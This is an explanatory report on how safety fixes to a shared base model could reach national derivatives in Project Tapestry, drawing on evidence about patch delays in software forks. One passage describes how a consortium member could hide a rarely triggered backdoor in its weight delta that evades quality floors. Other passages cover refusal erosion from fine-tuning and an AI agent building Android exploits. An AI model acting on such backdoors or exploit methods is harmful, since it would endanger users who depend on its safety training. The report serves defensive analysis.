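# How safety fixes can reach every fork of a jointly trained frontier model

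## A shared base model and its national derivatives

Training a frontier AI model costs far more than adapting an existing one. The AI Alliance (2026), a non-profit coalition for open AI, estimates that only organisations with budgets above $200 million can train a frontier model alone. *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* (Chavez, 2024) puts Taiwan's budget at $7.4 million for a national model that its developers adapted from an American company's open model. Countries can therefore share the cost of training one model, and each can then adapt it into a national version under its own control.

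Suppose that a year after release someone finds a safety defect in the shared model, meaning a reproducible way in which it behaves dangerously, such as giving harmful help that its makers trained it to refuse. The core team, which maintains the shared model, can correct it there. But the correction doesn't reach the national versions, because they are separate copies that their holders have already changed and put to use.

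The main current example is Project Tapestry, which the AI Alliance launched in April 2026. Its participants have trained only early test models so far. Any claim about repairing national versions of a jointly trained frontier model is therefore an inference from experiments on other models or from the history of shared software.

### Weights, fine-tuning and adapters

A language model is a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with a text to predict what comes next. According to Chavez, Singapore's first national models had between 3 and 7 billion weights, and GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion. Training sets the weights automatically. In the long first stage, called pretraining, a computer feeds the model a passage, compares its guess at the next word with the actual word, shifts the weights very slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess,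 and repeats this over billions or trillions of words. No one can tell everything the model will do by inspecting the resulting weights.

Whoever has a model's weights controls that copy of the model. RAND, an American research institute, warns that an attacker who steals the weights would have a nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them. This control also appeals to governments, because a model stored on their own machines keeps working whatever the original developer decides.

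Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data. Much safety training takes this form, and developers show the model examples of refusing dangerous requests or reward it for refusing them. Continued pretraining is closer to the first stage of training. The developer trains the model on a large amount of plain text, such as text in a language it knew badly, and this changes weights throughout the model. An adapter is a small set of additional weights that the developer trains while keeping the original weights frozen. This takes less computation, and the adapter works alongside the original weights and can be removed later.

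Singapore's SEA-LION v2, for example, is a derivative of Meta's Llama 3, and the Singaporean team that developed it is its holder. Chavez describes how the team took the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, continued its pretraining on Southeast Asian languages, and then tuned it to follow instructions in those languages.

### How Tapestry trains a model

In Tapestry, the members would train the shared base model together. *Project Tapestry* (2026), the AI Alliance's page for prospective partners, describes one core and many partner nodes. A node is an institution with its own data and computers, such as a national laboratory. The core sends every node a copy of the base. Each node trains the whole model on its own data for hundreds or thousands of steps, then sends back a weight delta, which is the difference between its final weights and the weights it received. Sensitive data stays at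 the node. The core reviews the deltas, merges them into the base and sends the result to the nodes for another round of training.

Write B for the weights of the base and d₁, d₂ and so on for the deltas from the nodes. In its simplest form the merge is a weighted sum:

B′ = B + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

The factors a₁ to aₙ set how much each node counts, so choosing them is a political matter as well as a technical one. The AI Alliance's *Base Model Training Work Group* still has to decide how to choose them without giving any one member control of the base model, and how often nodes should contribute.

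Outside this loop, any partner may make a derivative that it fully owns and controls. In the same notation, a derivative is D = B + t, where t is everything the holder's tuning changed. If the core team then corrects a defect, the base becomes B + f, but the derivative is still B + t. The scheme has no mechanism for applying f to derivatives, and whether a holder can simply add f to D is an experimental question.

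*Consortium Training* (Wampler, 2026) explains joint training to lay readers through the example of face recognition on phones. Each phone receives a model, trains it on its owner's face, and sends back an update for merging, while the pictures stay on the phone. In the ordinary version, every phone then gets the same merged model, so a correction made centrally arrives with the next round. A Tapestry partner also gets the new base, but the model it has deployed is its own derivative.

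This separation is deliberate. *A report from the first Project Tapestry planning workshop in Paris* (AI Alliance, 2026) records the principle as "anti-capture". Christopher Nguyễn of Aitomatic, a company in the consortium, said in Paris, "You can't participate and then have things yanked from you." He wanted the architecture itself to enforce this, since contracts and policies can change. Governments have the same worry about models from abroad. Chavez cites a report by Australia's national science agency, which gave as one reason for building sovereign models that foreign ones might be "abruptly changed in some way". A safety fix that the core team could push into every national model overnight would also be an abrupt change, even if its content were welcome, so the separation that protects holders from arbitrary changes also blocks well-intended ones.

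### Milestone Zero and the roadmap

The project's first results, which the AI Alliance calls Milestone Zero, date from 1 September 2026. Four sites trained and tuned shared models by exchanging only weights. The participants were BharatGen, India's publicly funded national AI effort, and Monash University in Australia, with further sites in Sydney and Virginia. The milestone included two proofs of concept, and the AI Alliance also published the unfavorable findings.

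Halving the number of merges while keeping total training constant made the result about a third worse, though the project's summary does not give the metric used. Unequal hardware also limited how much the sites benefited from one another's training. The Indian site had more computing and network capacity than the Australian one, so it finished its data first and merged only a couple of its peer's updates. When a peer dropped off the network, the others kept training from the latest update they had.

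That last result is a strength in a training system, but it complicates safety fixes, because a node that has lost contact keeps building on the last base it received, even if that base is defective. A holder whose hardware struggles to keep pace in training would probably also be slow to rebuild its derivative on a corrected base, though Milestone Zero did not test this.

The disappointing finding was that continued pretraining on culturally grounded data changed how a model answered surveys about values but did not significantly change how it behaved in open-ended use. The AI Alliance plans to work on that gap in Milestone One, scheduled for September to November 2026. The milestone is also meant to move training from two nodes to many and to turn a first set of data-governance requirements into a framework that partners can sign. None of its workstreams covers repairing derivatives.

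At the end of November, the newest posts on the AI Alliance's blog included no Milestone One results and no announcement of a first base model. The project page still listed the roadmap's September stage, a training platform for many nodes, as active. The roadmap schedules a small model trained from scratch and the first sovereign derivatives for the end of 2026, and early deployment in government and industry for the first half of 2027. A frontier-scale effort would follow in summer 2027 or later, and only if the project has found enough computing power, data and money.

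### The nearest existing national models

Several governments already have models built on base models that others trained. Taiwan's TAIDE started from Llama 2 and Llama 3, and its developers added government and media data, partly to give the island an alternative to Chinese chatbots. Some of Sweden's GPT-SW3 models are built on Llama 3. Chavez reports that Singapore trained the first version of SEA-LION from scratch, then built the second on Llama 3 and the third, in November 2024, on Google's Gemma 2. A defect in Llama 3 would concern the second version and anyone still running it, while the third has a different base.

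More recent cases broaden what might count as a derivative. TechNode Global reports that Gnani.ai in India is developing speech models based on Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, and that NAVER Cloud in South Korea is training its next HyperClova-X model using the architecture and datasets of Nemotron 3 Ultra. The first case is familiar, but the Korean model may not contain any of Nvidia's weights. If it doesn't, it could still pick up a defect from the datasets, and a patch to Nvidia's weights might not work on it.

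None of these holders helped make the base model they use. A Tapestry partner would, which should give it an established way to contact the core team and some say in what counts as a defect. Because this involvement doesn't affect how the weights behave, experiments on derivatives of Llama and Qwen, a Chinese family of open models, are the best available evidence.

Another joint effort is planned besides Tapestry. On 2 December 2026 the French presidency published a communiqué, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), on a new European laboratory. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* names it the European Future AI Lab and reports initial funding of more than €1 billion and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027. The lab is to work on frontier models and reduce Europe's reliance on American and Chinese suppliers. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle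 : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) reports that seven countries are behind the project and describes a non-profit laboratory with public computing time and €800 million in private commitments over five years. If those countries tune national versions of a common model, they will face the same maintenance problem.

### No published route into an existing derivative

The design is fairly specific about how an improvement enters the base. At the Paris workshop, Dean Wampler, who co-leads the architecture, described versioned contributions, the rollback of individual deltas, and review rights like those of open-source maintainers. The design is equally clear that the core redistributes the new base and the cycle repeats. It is less clear about what should then happen to a derivative that a partner built on the previous base.

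The June 2026 charter of the AI Alliance's *Sovereign Alignment Work Group*, in the project's public repository, comes closest to an answer. This group handles the tuning that turns the base into a national model. Its planned early deliverables include a "portability strategy for sovereign layers across base-model updates", and its open questions include how to keep those layers portable when the base changes. Portability would help because a holder could get the fix by moving its national layer from the old base to a corrected one.

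But this work has not yet been done, and the charter treats it as part of base updates in general. When a defect is urgent, the holder of a derivative also has to learn that a fix exists and find out whether its model has the defect, and somebody has to check that the repaired model is safe and still works properly in its language. The charter gives no procedure for any of this.

The AI Alliance's *Work Groups*, the repository's overview of who owns what, assigns "safety-preservation constraints" to the security group, release gates to the evaluation group, and rollout to participants to the deployment group. Any of them could take on the repair of existing derivatives, but none is listed as responsible for it. The overview's life-cycle diagram runs from data through base training and national alignment to deployment, with no arrow from a corrected base to a model already in service. The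 project's technical website, the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry*, still calls the groups provisional.

The partner page, the workshop report, the two charters and the overview do not describe how a fix would reach an existing derivative. This omission is understandable, because the project has not yet released its first base model. But its roadmap schedules the first derivatives within weeks, and arrangements for repair will be harder to add once partners have taken these models on a promise of full ownership.

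The workshop participants discussed several ways for members to contribute data, from open datasets to data that a partner uses "entirely within sovereign derivatives the consortium never sees". The core team may therefore have no copy of a derivative to test, and possibly no record that it exists.

### Where a defect comes from

Whether a corrected base would help a given derivative at all depends on the origin of the defect.

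Some defects come from the pretraining data, from which a model may have learned dangerous technical knowledge or a systematic falsehood. The cause of a defect can be hard to pin down, as a harmless factual error in Taiwan shows. In 2023 Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, released a test version of a language model that gave National Day as 1 October, which is China's National Day. The developers attributed such mistakes to hallucination and unexpected uses, while Chavez thinks training data from China probably made them worse.

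The core team can deal with a fault in the base's pretraining data by training a new base without the offending material, or by further training the existing base to remove the behaviour the fault caused. Future derivatives benefit either way, but existing ones keep the inherited behaviour unless their holders' own tuning happened to remove it.

Tapestry may not control the base model in its first phase. The base-training group plans to adopt an existing open-weights model, which anybody can download, and to move to bases the consortium owns once it has the computing power, data and experience. Until then the core team is itself downstream of another developer. Hector Liu of MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, argued in Paris that developers must be able to trace a model's behaviour back to its training data, so that a government can later audit a particular body of text or remove its influence.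 Tapestry could not trace behaviour to an adopted base's training data unless the original developer had published that data.

A defect can also enter through a member's contribution. A malicious member, or an intruder on a member's machines, could train a hidden behaviour into its delta. The scheme is designed to keep the data behind each delta from the core, which makes poisoning harder to detect. The AI Alliance's *Tapestry Consortium Training PoC*, a toy prototype, rejects contributions below a quality floor and caps the influence of any one participant. These measures would catch crude sabotage, but a delta that improves the model on ordinary tests and makes it misbehave only on a rare trigger could pass the floor. The cap would weaken the hidden behaviour without removing it.

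Once the core team has identified the node responsible, it can roll back that node's contribution, for example by subtracting a₃d₃ from the base if it was node 3. But the other nodes trained on the poisoned base after the bad merge, so their later deltas may carry some of the poison's influence. Derivatives that partners made between the merge and the rollback still contain the full contribution.

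A contributor can cause harm unintentionally. In the AI Alliance's *The Week AI Sovereignty Became an Engineering Discipline*, Wampler lists memorisation of private data among the hard problems of consortium training. If the base model memorises a hospital's records, derivatives in a dozen countries could inherit them. The core team can stop distributing that base model but cannot recall existing copies.

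A fix to the base seems most natural when a defect comes from shared safety training. If the core team taught the model to refuse a certain request in English but never checked Hindi, for example, it can add the missing training and publish a new version. However, it is unsettled how much safety training will be shared. The workshop report lists "safety work" among the things that can happen locally, and the alignment charter leaves open which parts of safety belong in the base. If the core team does less of the safety training, it can correct fewer defects for everyone.

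That leaves the holder's own tuning, which can damage a model that was sound on arrival. A contributor to Tapestry's repository found this while testing whether continued pretraining on Arabic texts about law, religion and family life would move a model's values towards those of Egypt (jneums (2026), in *[EXP-001] Cultural-CPT validation harness + Egypt/Arabic pilot (sovereign-alignment)*). The model was Qwen3-4B, with about 4 billion weights. In one run, on some 800,000 tokens (word fragments) of Arabic Wikipedia, its score on a refusal test fell from 1.00 to 0.88. The drop of 0.125 exceeded the limit of 0.10 that the contributor had set. The score for general knowledge stayed at 0.79, so a holder who tested only general knowledge would have missed the damage. Mixing general English text into the training, a common remedy for forgetting, did not restore the refusals.

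This evidence is thin. It comes from one contributor's open proposal and covers one small model. The test compares the probabilities the model assigns to a refusing and a complying opening, and does not examine full answers. An earlier run on about 300,000 tokens left refusals near 1.00. But the texts were harmless encyclopaedia articles, the kind of material national developers intend to add.

The case also shows that the origins of a defect can overlap. jneums later concluded that the tuning had weakened safety training the model already had, and that the Arabic text as such was not the cause, because the version of Qwen without that earlier training kept its refusal score. One can attribute the defect to the holder, whose tuning produced it, or to the original developers, whose safety training a modest amount of harmless text can erode. A core team that took the second view could build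 a more robust base model, which would improve later derivatives, but the holder would still need to repair the damaged one.

### Why a model has no lines to patch

Programmers can usually trace a fault in ordinary software to specific lines of code. They then publish a patch that lists the lines to delete and their replacements. Anyone who maintains a modified copy can read the patch and, if those lines are unchanged in the copy, can often apply it as is.

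A model has no single place to patch. It refuses a dangerous request through arithmetic over a great many weights, and the same weights help it translate Arabic or add up a bill. The jneums experiment trained all of the model's weights, as continued pretraining commonly does, and a derivative made this way has no untouched region where a patch could be applied. The base and the derivative both have a two-billionth weight, but its value may differ between them, and its effect depends on all the other weights. A fix therefore has to be further training or a change to a large set of weights, and the only way to find out what it did is to test the repaired model.

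Adapters ease the difficulty somewhat. A holder who left the base weights frozen can at least replace them with corrected ones, provided the new base has the same structure. However, the adapter was trained to fit the old weights, so it may work less well on the new ones or undo part of the correction. The alignment group's charter includes the question of when continued pretraining is necessary and when adapters or lighter tuning are enough. The question seems to be meant to address cultural depth, but the answer will also determine how hard each national model is to repair.

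## How long fixes take to reach forks of shared software

Modified copies of a program, called forks, often receive a fix weeks, months or even years after the original project publishes it, even though conventional software should be the easy case because its patches are readable. The patch delay is the time between a fix being published upstream, in the project it comes from, and reaching a given version downstream. Nobody has measured this delay for national derivatives of a jointly trained frontier model, because none exist yet, so this section covers the record for software.

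### From Linux to Android phones

Android uses a modified Linux kernel, the core program that controls a device's hardware and what each app is allowed to do. Linux developers fix a flaw in their newest version and copy the fix into the older versions they still support. Google then merges the fix into its common kernel branches, which are separately maintained versions of the code, and phone makers build their firmware from one of those branches.

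*Aftershock* (Shehada and Qian, 2026) followed fixes along this route. The study began with 10,301 Linux flaws that had a CVE number, an identifier in a public catalogue of known flaws. Screening left 152 that looked relevant to Android. An AI agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol triggered 38 of these from an ordinary app, and for 17 of them it built a working attack that gave the app full control of a virtual phone. An automatic checker that the agent could not access confirmed each success. The delay figures cover those 17 flaws.

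For the common kernel branches, each case pairs one flaw with one branch. In 201 cases, the branch was vulnerable and later received the fix, after a median of 21.5 days and a maximum of 94.7 days. In another 196, the fix had not arrived when the study closed or when support for the branch ended. With those cases included, the median is at least 71.4 days.

Fixes took a median of 181 days to reach Google's Pixel 9 and Pixel 10 phones, but this figure comes from only eight cases, each one flaw on one phone model. Another nine cases were still unfixed after a median of 154 days. The count stops when Google publishes the firmware, so it excludes the time owners take to install it.

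A successful attack took the agent a median of 14.3 hours of working time and $321 in model fees. These medians leave out the 21 failed attempts, most of which hit a $1,250 spending limit. Including failures and screening, each working attack cost $1,692, which is still cheap. Attackers can use a public fix to locate the flaw, and every downstream version without the fix remains a target. Of the Pixel firmware images that Shehada and Qian examined, 64.1% contained at least one of the 17 flaws after its CVE entry was public.

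Two phone models from one company are a narrow sample, and other makers may well be slower than Google, which also maintains the common branches. *An Investigation of the Android Kernel Patch Ecosystem* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) covered more than 20 phone models from several makers and over 600 kernel images. Nearly half of the flaws stayed open on phones for roughly 200 days or more after the first public patch, and between 10% and 30% stayed open for a year or more. The Pixel figure of 181 days is therefore unlikely to be a fluke, even though it comes from only eight cases.

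### Delay, coverage and exposure

The medians of 21.5 and 71.4 days come from the same study of the same branches. The 21.5-day median covers only fixes that arrived. It excludes the worst cases, because a fix that never arrives has no delay to measure.

Two further measures bring them back. Coverage is the share of affected versions that have the fix and in which somebody has shown that it works. Exposure is the total time that affected versions spend in use without the fix once it is public. If N versions are affected and C(t) is the coverage t days after publication, the exposure up to day T is

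E(T) = N × ∫₀ᵀ (1 − C(t)) dt

Version-days are the number of days each version has gone without the fix, added up over all versions. Ten versions that each wait 30 days add 300 version-days. A single version that nobody fixes adds as many in ten months.

In the Android data, the 201 pairs that received a fix waited 32.4 days on average, or about 6,500 branch-days in total. The 196 pairs that did not receive one had waited at least 203.8 days on average, or about 39,900 branch-days. Averaging only the patched pairs would therefore leave out about 86% of the measured exposure. Branch-days are an imperfect measure of the danger to phone owners, because a phone can move from an unpatched branch to a patched one. Four of the eight Pixel fixes arrived that way.

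The measured delay also depends on when the count starts. The Pixel median falls from 181 to 149.5 days if the count starts when the CVE entry appears instead of when the fix appears.

### Forks of Bitcoin and Ethereum

Cryptocurrencies are a closer parallel to national models than phones are. Many began as copies of Bitcoin's or Ethereum's code, which their developers then changed independently, with no obligation to the original project.

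In *Estimating Patch Propagation Times across (Blockchain) Forks*, Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2022) studied 47 Bitcoin patches in five forks. These forks often import patches by rebasing, which means rebuilding their own changes on a newer Bitcoin version, and this overwrites the dates when patches were applied. The team therefore estimated each delay from GitHub's activity logs in three ways and kept the shortest estimate, so the real delays may be longer. Dash usually took 200 to 400 days to apply a patch, Litecoin 100 to 500 and Dogecoin 50 to 600. One patch from 2014 reached Dogecoin after 106 days and Monacoin after 1,092.

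*BlockScope* (Yi, Fang and colleagues, 2022) searched 11 forks of Bitcoin and five of Ethereum for flaws that 38 upstream patches had corrected. The tool found 101 open flaws in 13 of the 16 forks, and the researchers found nine more by hand. The Bitcoin forks had fixed 119 (53%) of the flaws they had inherited and left 104 open. The Ethereum forks had fixed 19 (76%) and left six open, though that percentage is based on only six patches. Most of the Bitcoin forks that the team could measure typically took over 200 days to adopt a fix, while half of the fixes in the Ethereum forks came within about 100 days.

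Five of the Bitcoin forks had fixed too few flaws for Yi and colleagues to analyse their delays, and those five held 65 of the 104 open flaws. Delay figures can be misleading because they cover only the fixes a fork adopted. DigiByte had left 11 flaws open, and its developers never answered the researchers' reports. It would still look best on delay alone, because it was the only fork to keep pace with Bitcoin's own releases on the fixes it did adopt.

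Dash was comparatively quick to apply patches in the first study but particularly slow in the second, with some delays above 1,000 days. The studies used different patches and measured the delay to different endpoints. Andreina and colleagues measured to the earliest trace of a patch in a fork's code, while Yi and colleagues measured to a release that users could install, which is closer to what matters for safety.

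### Neovim, npm and some faster cases

Neovim is a text editor that split off from Vim, an older editor, in 2014, and its developers work hard to keep up with Vim's changes. In *Automating Zero-Shot Patch Porting for Hard Forks*, Pan, Hu and colleagues (2024) identified 6,487 patches that Neovim had ported from Vim by August 2023. These included 134 security patches, about 76% of the Vim patches they could link to CVE entries. The median delay for the security patches was 37 days, but more than a quarter took over three months. The 24% that Neovim had not ported may include fixes for code it no longer contains, so their absence does not necessarily leave Neovim vulnerable.

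Unlike a fork, a project that uses a package from npm, the main library collection for JavaScript, normally leaves the package's code alone and names the version it wants. Adopting a fix can be as simple as changing the version number, but it still takes months. Chinthanet, Kula and colleagues (2019) studied 1,290 releases that contained security fixes. Projects that used the package directly adopted a fix after a median of 164 days if it came in the newest line of versions, and after 89 days if it came in an older line that the developers still supported. Projects adopted fixes for severe flaws faster, in 91 days compared with 194 for flaws of medium severity.

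*Original Sin of npm* (2026) reports a much larger average, about four years and eleven months from the upload of the first vulnerable version to the fix. That period includes the years before anyone knew about the flaw, so it is a poor measure of how quickly people act on a fix.

*Tracing Vulnerabilities in Maven* (2025) studied Maven, Java's equivalent of npm, and found a median delay of 151 days in cases where the fix was already available. Hasan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation*, tracked 832 flaws across 44,450 pairings of a flaw with an exposed project, and could observe the project adopting the fix in only 1,677. Projects that had switched on automatic version updates adopted fixes after a median of 10.4 days, compared with 110.6 days for projects without the updating tool. Careful developers are perhaps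 more likely to switch on such updates, so the tool may not explain the whole difference.

Forks can also adopt changes quickly when their maintainers are willing. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, studied 3,820 actively maintained forks on GitHub and traced 33,767 changes from their creation to the last fork that adopted them. The median time was 3.17 days, and 90% of the changes finished spreading within about 50 days. The sample includes only active forks and only changes that spread, and most of those changes were unrelated to security, so the study provides little evidence about forks whose maintainers are unwilling to adopt a fix.

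### What lengthens the delay

The most obvious cause of delay is that fixes pass through a chain of intermediaries. On many Android phones, a fix goes from Linux to Google, then to the chip maker, then to the phone maker, and each company tends to wait for the one before it. The same happens on npm, where Chinthanet and colleagues measured a median additional delay of 157 days at the second step of a dependency chain and 130 days at the third. Chip-related flaws take especially long to fix. Manufacturers need between 180 days and a year to resolve 95% of them, according to *Vulnerability, Where Art Thou* (2024). Since Android 8, Google has shortened part of the chain by standardising the interfaces between Android and the chip makers' code, so phone makers can ship a general Android update without waiting for the chip maker.

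National models could easily form such chains. A ministry might tune its country's derivative further for its own use, and would then depend on both the national holder and the core team for fixes. If Tapestry starts from another developer's open model, as planned, the chain will begin one step earlier, with that developer.

Diverged code is harder to deal with than a slow intermediary. One small Vim patch took 568 days to reach Neovim. By then Neovim's developers had changed the lines around the bug, so the standard patching tool could not apply the fix, and somebody had to rewrite it by hand. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All* (2026) also reports that porting fixes across versions or projects often causes substantial delays. Much of the work of Linux distributions is carrying new fixes into older code. Li, Zhang and colleagues examined the distributions' practice in *An Investigation of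 Patch Porting Practices of the Linux Kernel Ecosystem* (2024).

Downstream developers often do not know that a change is a security fix. In the Maven sample, 43% of fixes carried no public sign of the flaw they repaired. Labeling a fix can alert attackers, but without a label, downstream developers pick it up only by chance or routine. Labels seem to help. Neovim took a median of 37 days to port security patches, while nearly half of all the patches it ported took more than 180 days. After Yi and colleagues wrote to Dogecoin's developers, the developers quickly released fixes for two flaws that had CVE numbers and put several flaws without CVE numbers on a to-do list.

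Android shows the limits of labelling. Only three of the 17 flaws in Shehada and Qian's study had appeared in Google's security bulletin, and some of the unlisted ones stayed open for five or six months after a corrected kernel was ready for the affected line of phones. But a much-discussed flaw with a published, working Android attack also stayed open on Pixel phones for another 62 days.

Forks also delay fixes by importing updates in batches. When Andreina and colleagues plotted DigiByte's and Monacoin's delays against the dates of the Bitcoin patches, the points fell along downward slopes. Patches from very different dates had arrived on the same day, so the oldest had waited longest. Upstream projects also bundle fixes with other changes. On npm, the fix itself had a median size of ten lines, in a release that changed 219, so a developer who wants the fix has to accept and test the other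 changes too.

A device can receive regular updates and still lack a particular fix. A kernel branch that fixed one flaw was available on 1 July 2026, but the Pixel 10 was still on an older branch on 15 September. Between those dates, Google released three firmware updates for the phone, two of which updated the kernel.

Fixes sometimes fail to reach forks promptly because too few people maintain them. Lefeuvre, Reux and colleagues (2025), in *Did You Forkget It*, searched the shared history of public code and found 1.7 million forks that appeared to lack a known fix. Most were probably inactive or personal copies. They audited 195 cases by hand from popular forks with serious flaws and confirmed 135. Maintainers sent thirteen replies, nine of which confirmed the flaw. Sony's developers repaired their fork within days, but most of those who replied said they lacked the resources to deal with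 the problem.

### Twenty derivatives

All this concerns single forks. A consortium also has to ask when the last one is safe, and the arithmetic there is unkind. Take an invented case with 20 affected derivatives, each of which has a 95% chance of carrying a working fix after three months, independently of the others. On average 19 are fixed. The chance that all of them are is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

so in nearly two cases out of three at least one country is still running the defect. For a 95% chance that all 20 are fixed, each would need a probability p with p²⁰ = 0.95, which gives p ≈ 0.997. Each holder's failure rate would have to fall from one in 20 to about one in 390.

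Software forks have fallen far short of this. Suppose 20 holders, again acting independently, each matched Neovim's speed on the security patches it ported. More than a quarter of those patches took over three months, so the chance that all 20 holders would finish within three months is below 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. On average, at least five derivatives would still lack the fix.

Assuming independence is convenient but probably wrong, because the core team's fix may be faulty or all the holders may rely on the same inadequate test. Suppose there is a 4% chance that the fix fails everywhere, and that each holder otherwise succeeds with probability 0.99. Each derivative still has about a 95% chance of being safe (0.96 × 0.99). But compared with the independent case, the chance that all 20 are fixed rises to 0.96 × 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.79, and the chance that all 20 fail together rises from almost zero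 to 4%. Average coverage would not reveal this difference, because it is the same in both cases.

Correlated failure also limits the chance of complete coverage. If there is a 4% risk that the fix is faulty, that chance cannot exceed 96%, however diligent the holders are. *Security Fix Dynamics* (2026) cites a study of more than 4,000 security fixes in 682 open-source projects, in which Li and Paxson estimated that about 7% were incomplete and 5% introduced a new problem. A 7% risk would lower the limit to 93%, putting the 95% target out of reach. Faulty fixes have to be caught before release, because chasing slow holders does not raise this limit.

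### How far the comparison carries over to models

The organisational causes of delay should mostly apply to national derivatives too. Their holders would have their own release schedules and priorities, and each new base model would combine many changes. A holder could easily miss an important fix among them, or delay the whole update because testing it takes months.

Publishing a fix may be riskier for models than for software. The agent in the Android study needed hours to turn a fix into an attack, but if a model's defect is that it answers a certain kind of dangerous request, a clear description of it may be most of what an attacker needs. This is a reason to warn holders before publication, as some software projects do with their forks.

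The analogy is weaker on the technical side, and most of the differences make the problem harder for models. Li and Paxson found that the median security fix changed seven lines, which a programmer can read and compare with the fork. Nobody can check a change to a model's weights that way. Divergence from the original also gives a model less protection. Lefeuvre and colleagues could set aside 43% of the cases at one stage of their filtering because a file changed by the fix no longer existed in the fork. A fine-tuned model has no missing file that could rule out the defect, so its holder has to test for it.

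Old copies also matter more for models than for phones. A flaw in a phone's kernel endangers that phone's owner, and an attacker gains nothing by keeping an unpatched phone. But if a holder ever published the unpatched weights of a model, somebody who wants harmful help can keep a copy and go on using it. In that case, even if every holder applied the fix, it would protect only the people who use the models that the holders run.

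The consortium's twenty institutions have budgets, named contacts and an agreement between them, so they are easier to reach than thousands of volunteers and might do as well as the active forks that Zhu and colleagues studied. But the shortest median time in the Maven data, 10.4 days, was for projects that had automated their version updates. A Tapestry holder could automate safety fixes in a similar way, though it would give up some of the control that the project promises.

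## Finding which derivatives carry the defect

The arithmetic for 20 derivatives assumes that the core team knows there are 20 and can tell which have the defect. In Tapestry, the team may not know how many derivatives exist or which ones have the defect.

Software suppliers have a standard format, VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange), for declaring whether a known flaw affects one of their products. *Minimum Requirements for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2023), published by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, lists what a VEX statement must contain. CISA's *VEX Use Cases* (2022) allows four statuses. "Not affected" means the flaw requires no repair in that product. "Affected" means users should act, and the supplier has to tell them how. "Fixed" means this version contains a fix, and "under investigation" means the supplier does not know yet whether the flaw affects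 the product.

A core team could use the same statuses. It would first reproduce the defect in the base to get a set of test prompts and a failure rate for comparison. It would then look up every derivative of an affected base version, mark each one "under investigation", and either run the prompts on it or ask the holder to do so. The team would publish each derivative's status based on the result.

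A claim that a model is "not affected" needs stricter evidence than the same claim about software. CISA's *VEX Status Justification* (2022) covers the reasons a software supplier can give for that status. A model's holder can offer only test results, so its statement should name the test, the number of prompts and the exact weights. If the holder tunes the model again, those results no longer apply.

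CISA's *When to Issue a VEX* (2023) treats whether and when to publish a statement as a business decision for most suppliers. That approach would work badly for a consortium, because users could easily take a holder's silence to mean that its model doesn't have the defect.

### What the register has to record

The procedure depends on a register of derivatives. Each entry needs at least five things.

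| Entry | Why the core team needs it |
|---|---|
| Exact version of the base | To tell whether the holder started from a version with the defect |
| Training method | To judge how far the derivative has moved from the base and what kind of fix might work |
| Merged weights | To know whether the base is still separable and whether another model's defects came in |
| Contact | To reach somebody who can test and change the model |
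| Places of deployment | To find the running copies and decide which are most urgent |

"Merged" can mean two things here. A holder that trained an adapter can fold it into the base weights, but unless it kept a separate copy of the adapter, it can't simply swap in a corrected base. A holder can also average its derivative with another institution's model, and the result may have the defects of either parent.

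An entry should also list anything that others have built on the derivative, because a register that covers only the national holders' versions would miss one that a ministry built from them. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) traced fine-tuning chains among 109,211 models. Most chains were at most two generations deep, but the longest had 40, and 42.8% of the base models were themselves fine-tuned from other models.

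### Gaps in the public record

The best evidence on voluntary registration comes from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Developers there can name a model's parent in an optional "base_model" tag, which nobody verifies. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, counted 1,922,385 models in August 2025. Only 29.6% had the tag, and 7.1% named their training datasets. Some untagged models have no parent to declare, so these figures don't show that 70% of derivatives are undeclared.

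Other studies find poor records. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study of 1.82 million models in which 96% had at least one critical field missing or wrong. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) found that the basic fields were mostly complete in 97,940 automatically generated inventories, but the documentation that developers write was much less complete.

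Documentation also tends to get shorter with each generation of derivatives. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) found that about a third of 1.86 million models had no model card, the page on which developers describe a model, and that cards tended to shorten from parent to child. One IBM model had 146 declared descendants over five generations. The developers of the last generation, who are least likely to hear from IBM, probably also document the least.

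These gaps limit any attempt to trace a defect. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, started from 16,977 models with publicly flagged security flaws, such as files that can run hidden code when someone loads them. Following the tags, they found 419 fine-tuned derivatives, and the true number is probably higher. Even when a derivative declared a flagged parent, it didn't always have the parent's flaw. Only some of the 24 fine-tuned versions of one flagged text classifier had inherited its unsafe file format.

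A consortium can do better than a public website because it can require anyone who receives the base model to register. But it has less control over third parties who build on a national derivative, so the problems shown in the Hugging Face figures could recur among their models.

### Software forks carry a readable history

For software, an investigator can often find unregistered forks from the code's history. Lefeuvre and colleagues used this history to look for one-day vulnerabilities, flaws that are publicly known and fixed upstream but still present in a fork. Their method relies on Git, the usual system for recording changes to code. Git gives every saved change, or commit, an identifier that depends on its content and on the commits before it. Forks therefore have the same identifiers for the commits they share.

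The researchers used Software Heritage, a public archive that joins more than 5 billion commits into one graph. From a database of known flaws, they took the commit that introduced each flaw and the one that fixed it. Their program then followed the introducing commit's descendants through every fork and marked each one as unpatched unless its history included the fix, either directly or through a merge. If a fork's latest commit was unpatched, they presumed the fork vulnerable.

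PANDA, a program analysis tool, shows why the joined history helps. It split from the emulator QEMU and developed separately for over a decade. A conventional scan for a QEMU flaw checks only QEMU's own history, so it misses every commit that exists only in PANDA. The joined graph revealed the flaw in PANDA. Starting from 7,162 repositories, Lefeuvre and colleagues found 2.2 million forks with potentially vulnerable commits of their own.

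The program may not recognise a fix that a maintainer has copied across, because the copy gets a new identifier. Adding a step that compares the content of changes raised the share of audited alarms that were correct from 41% to 69%. The search also excludes private forks.

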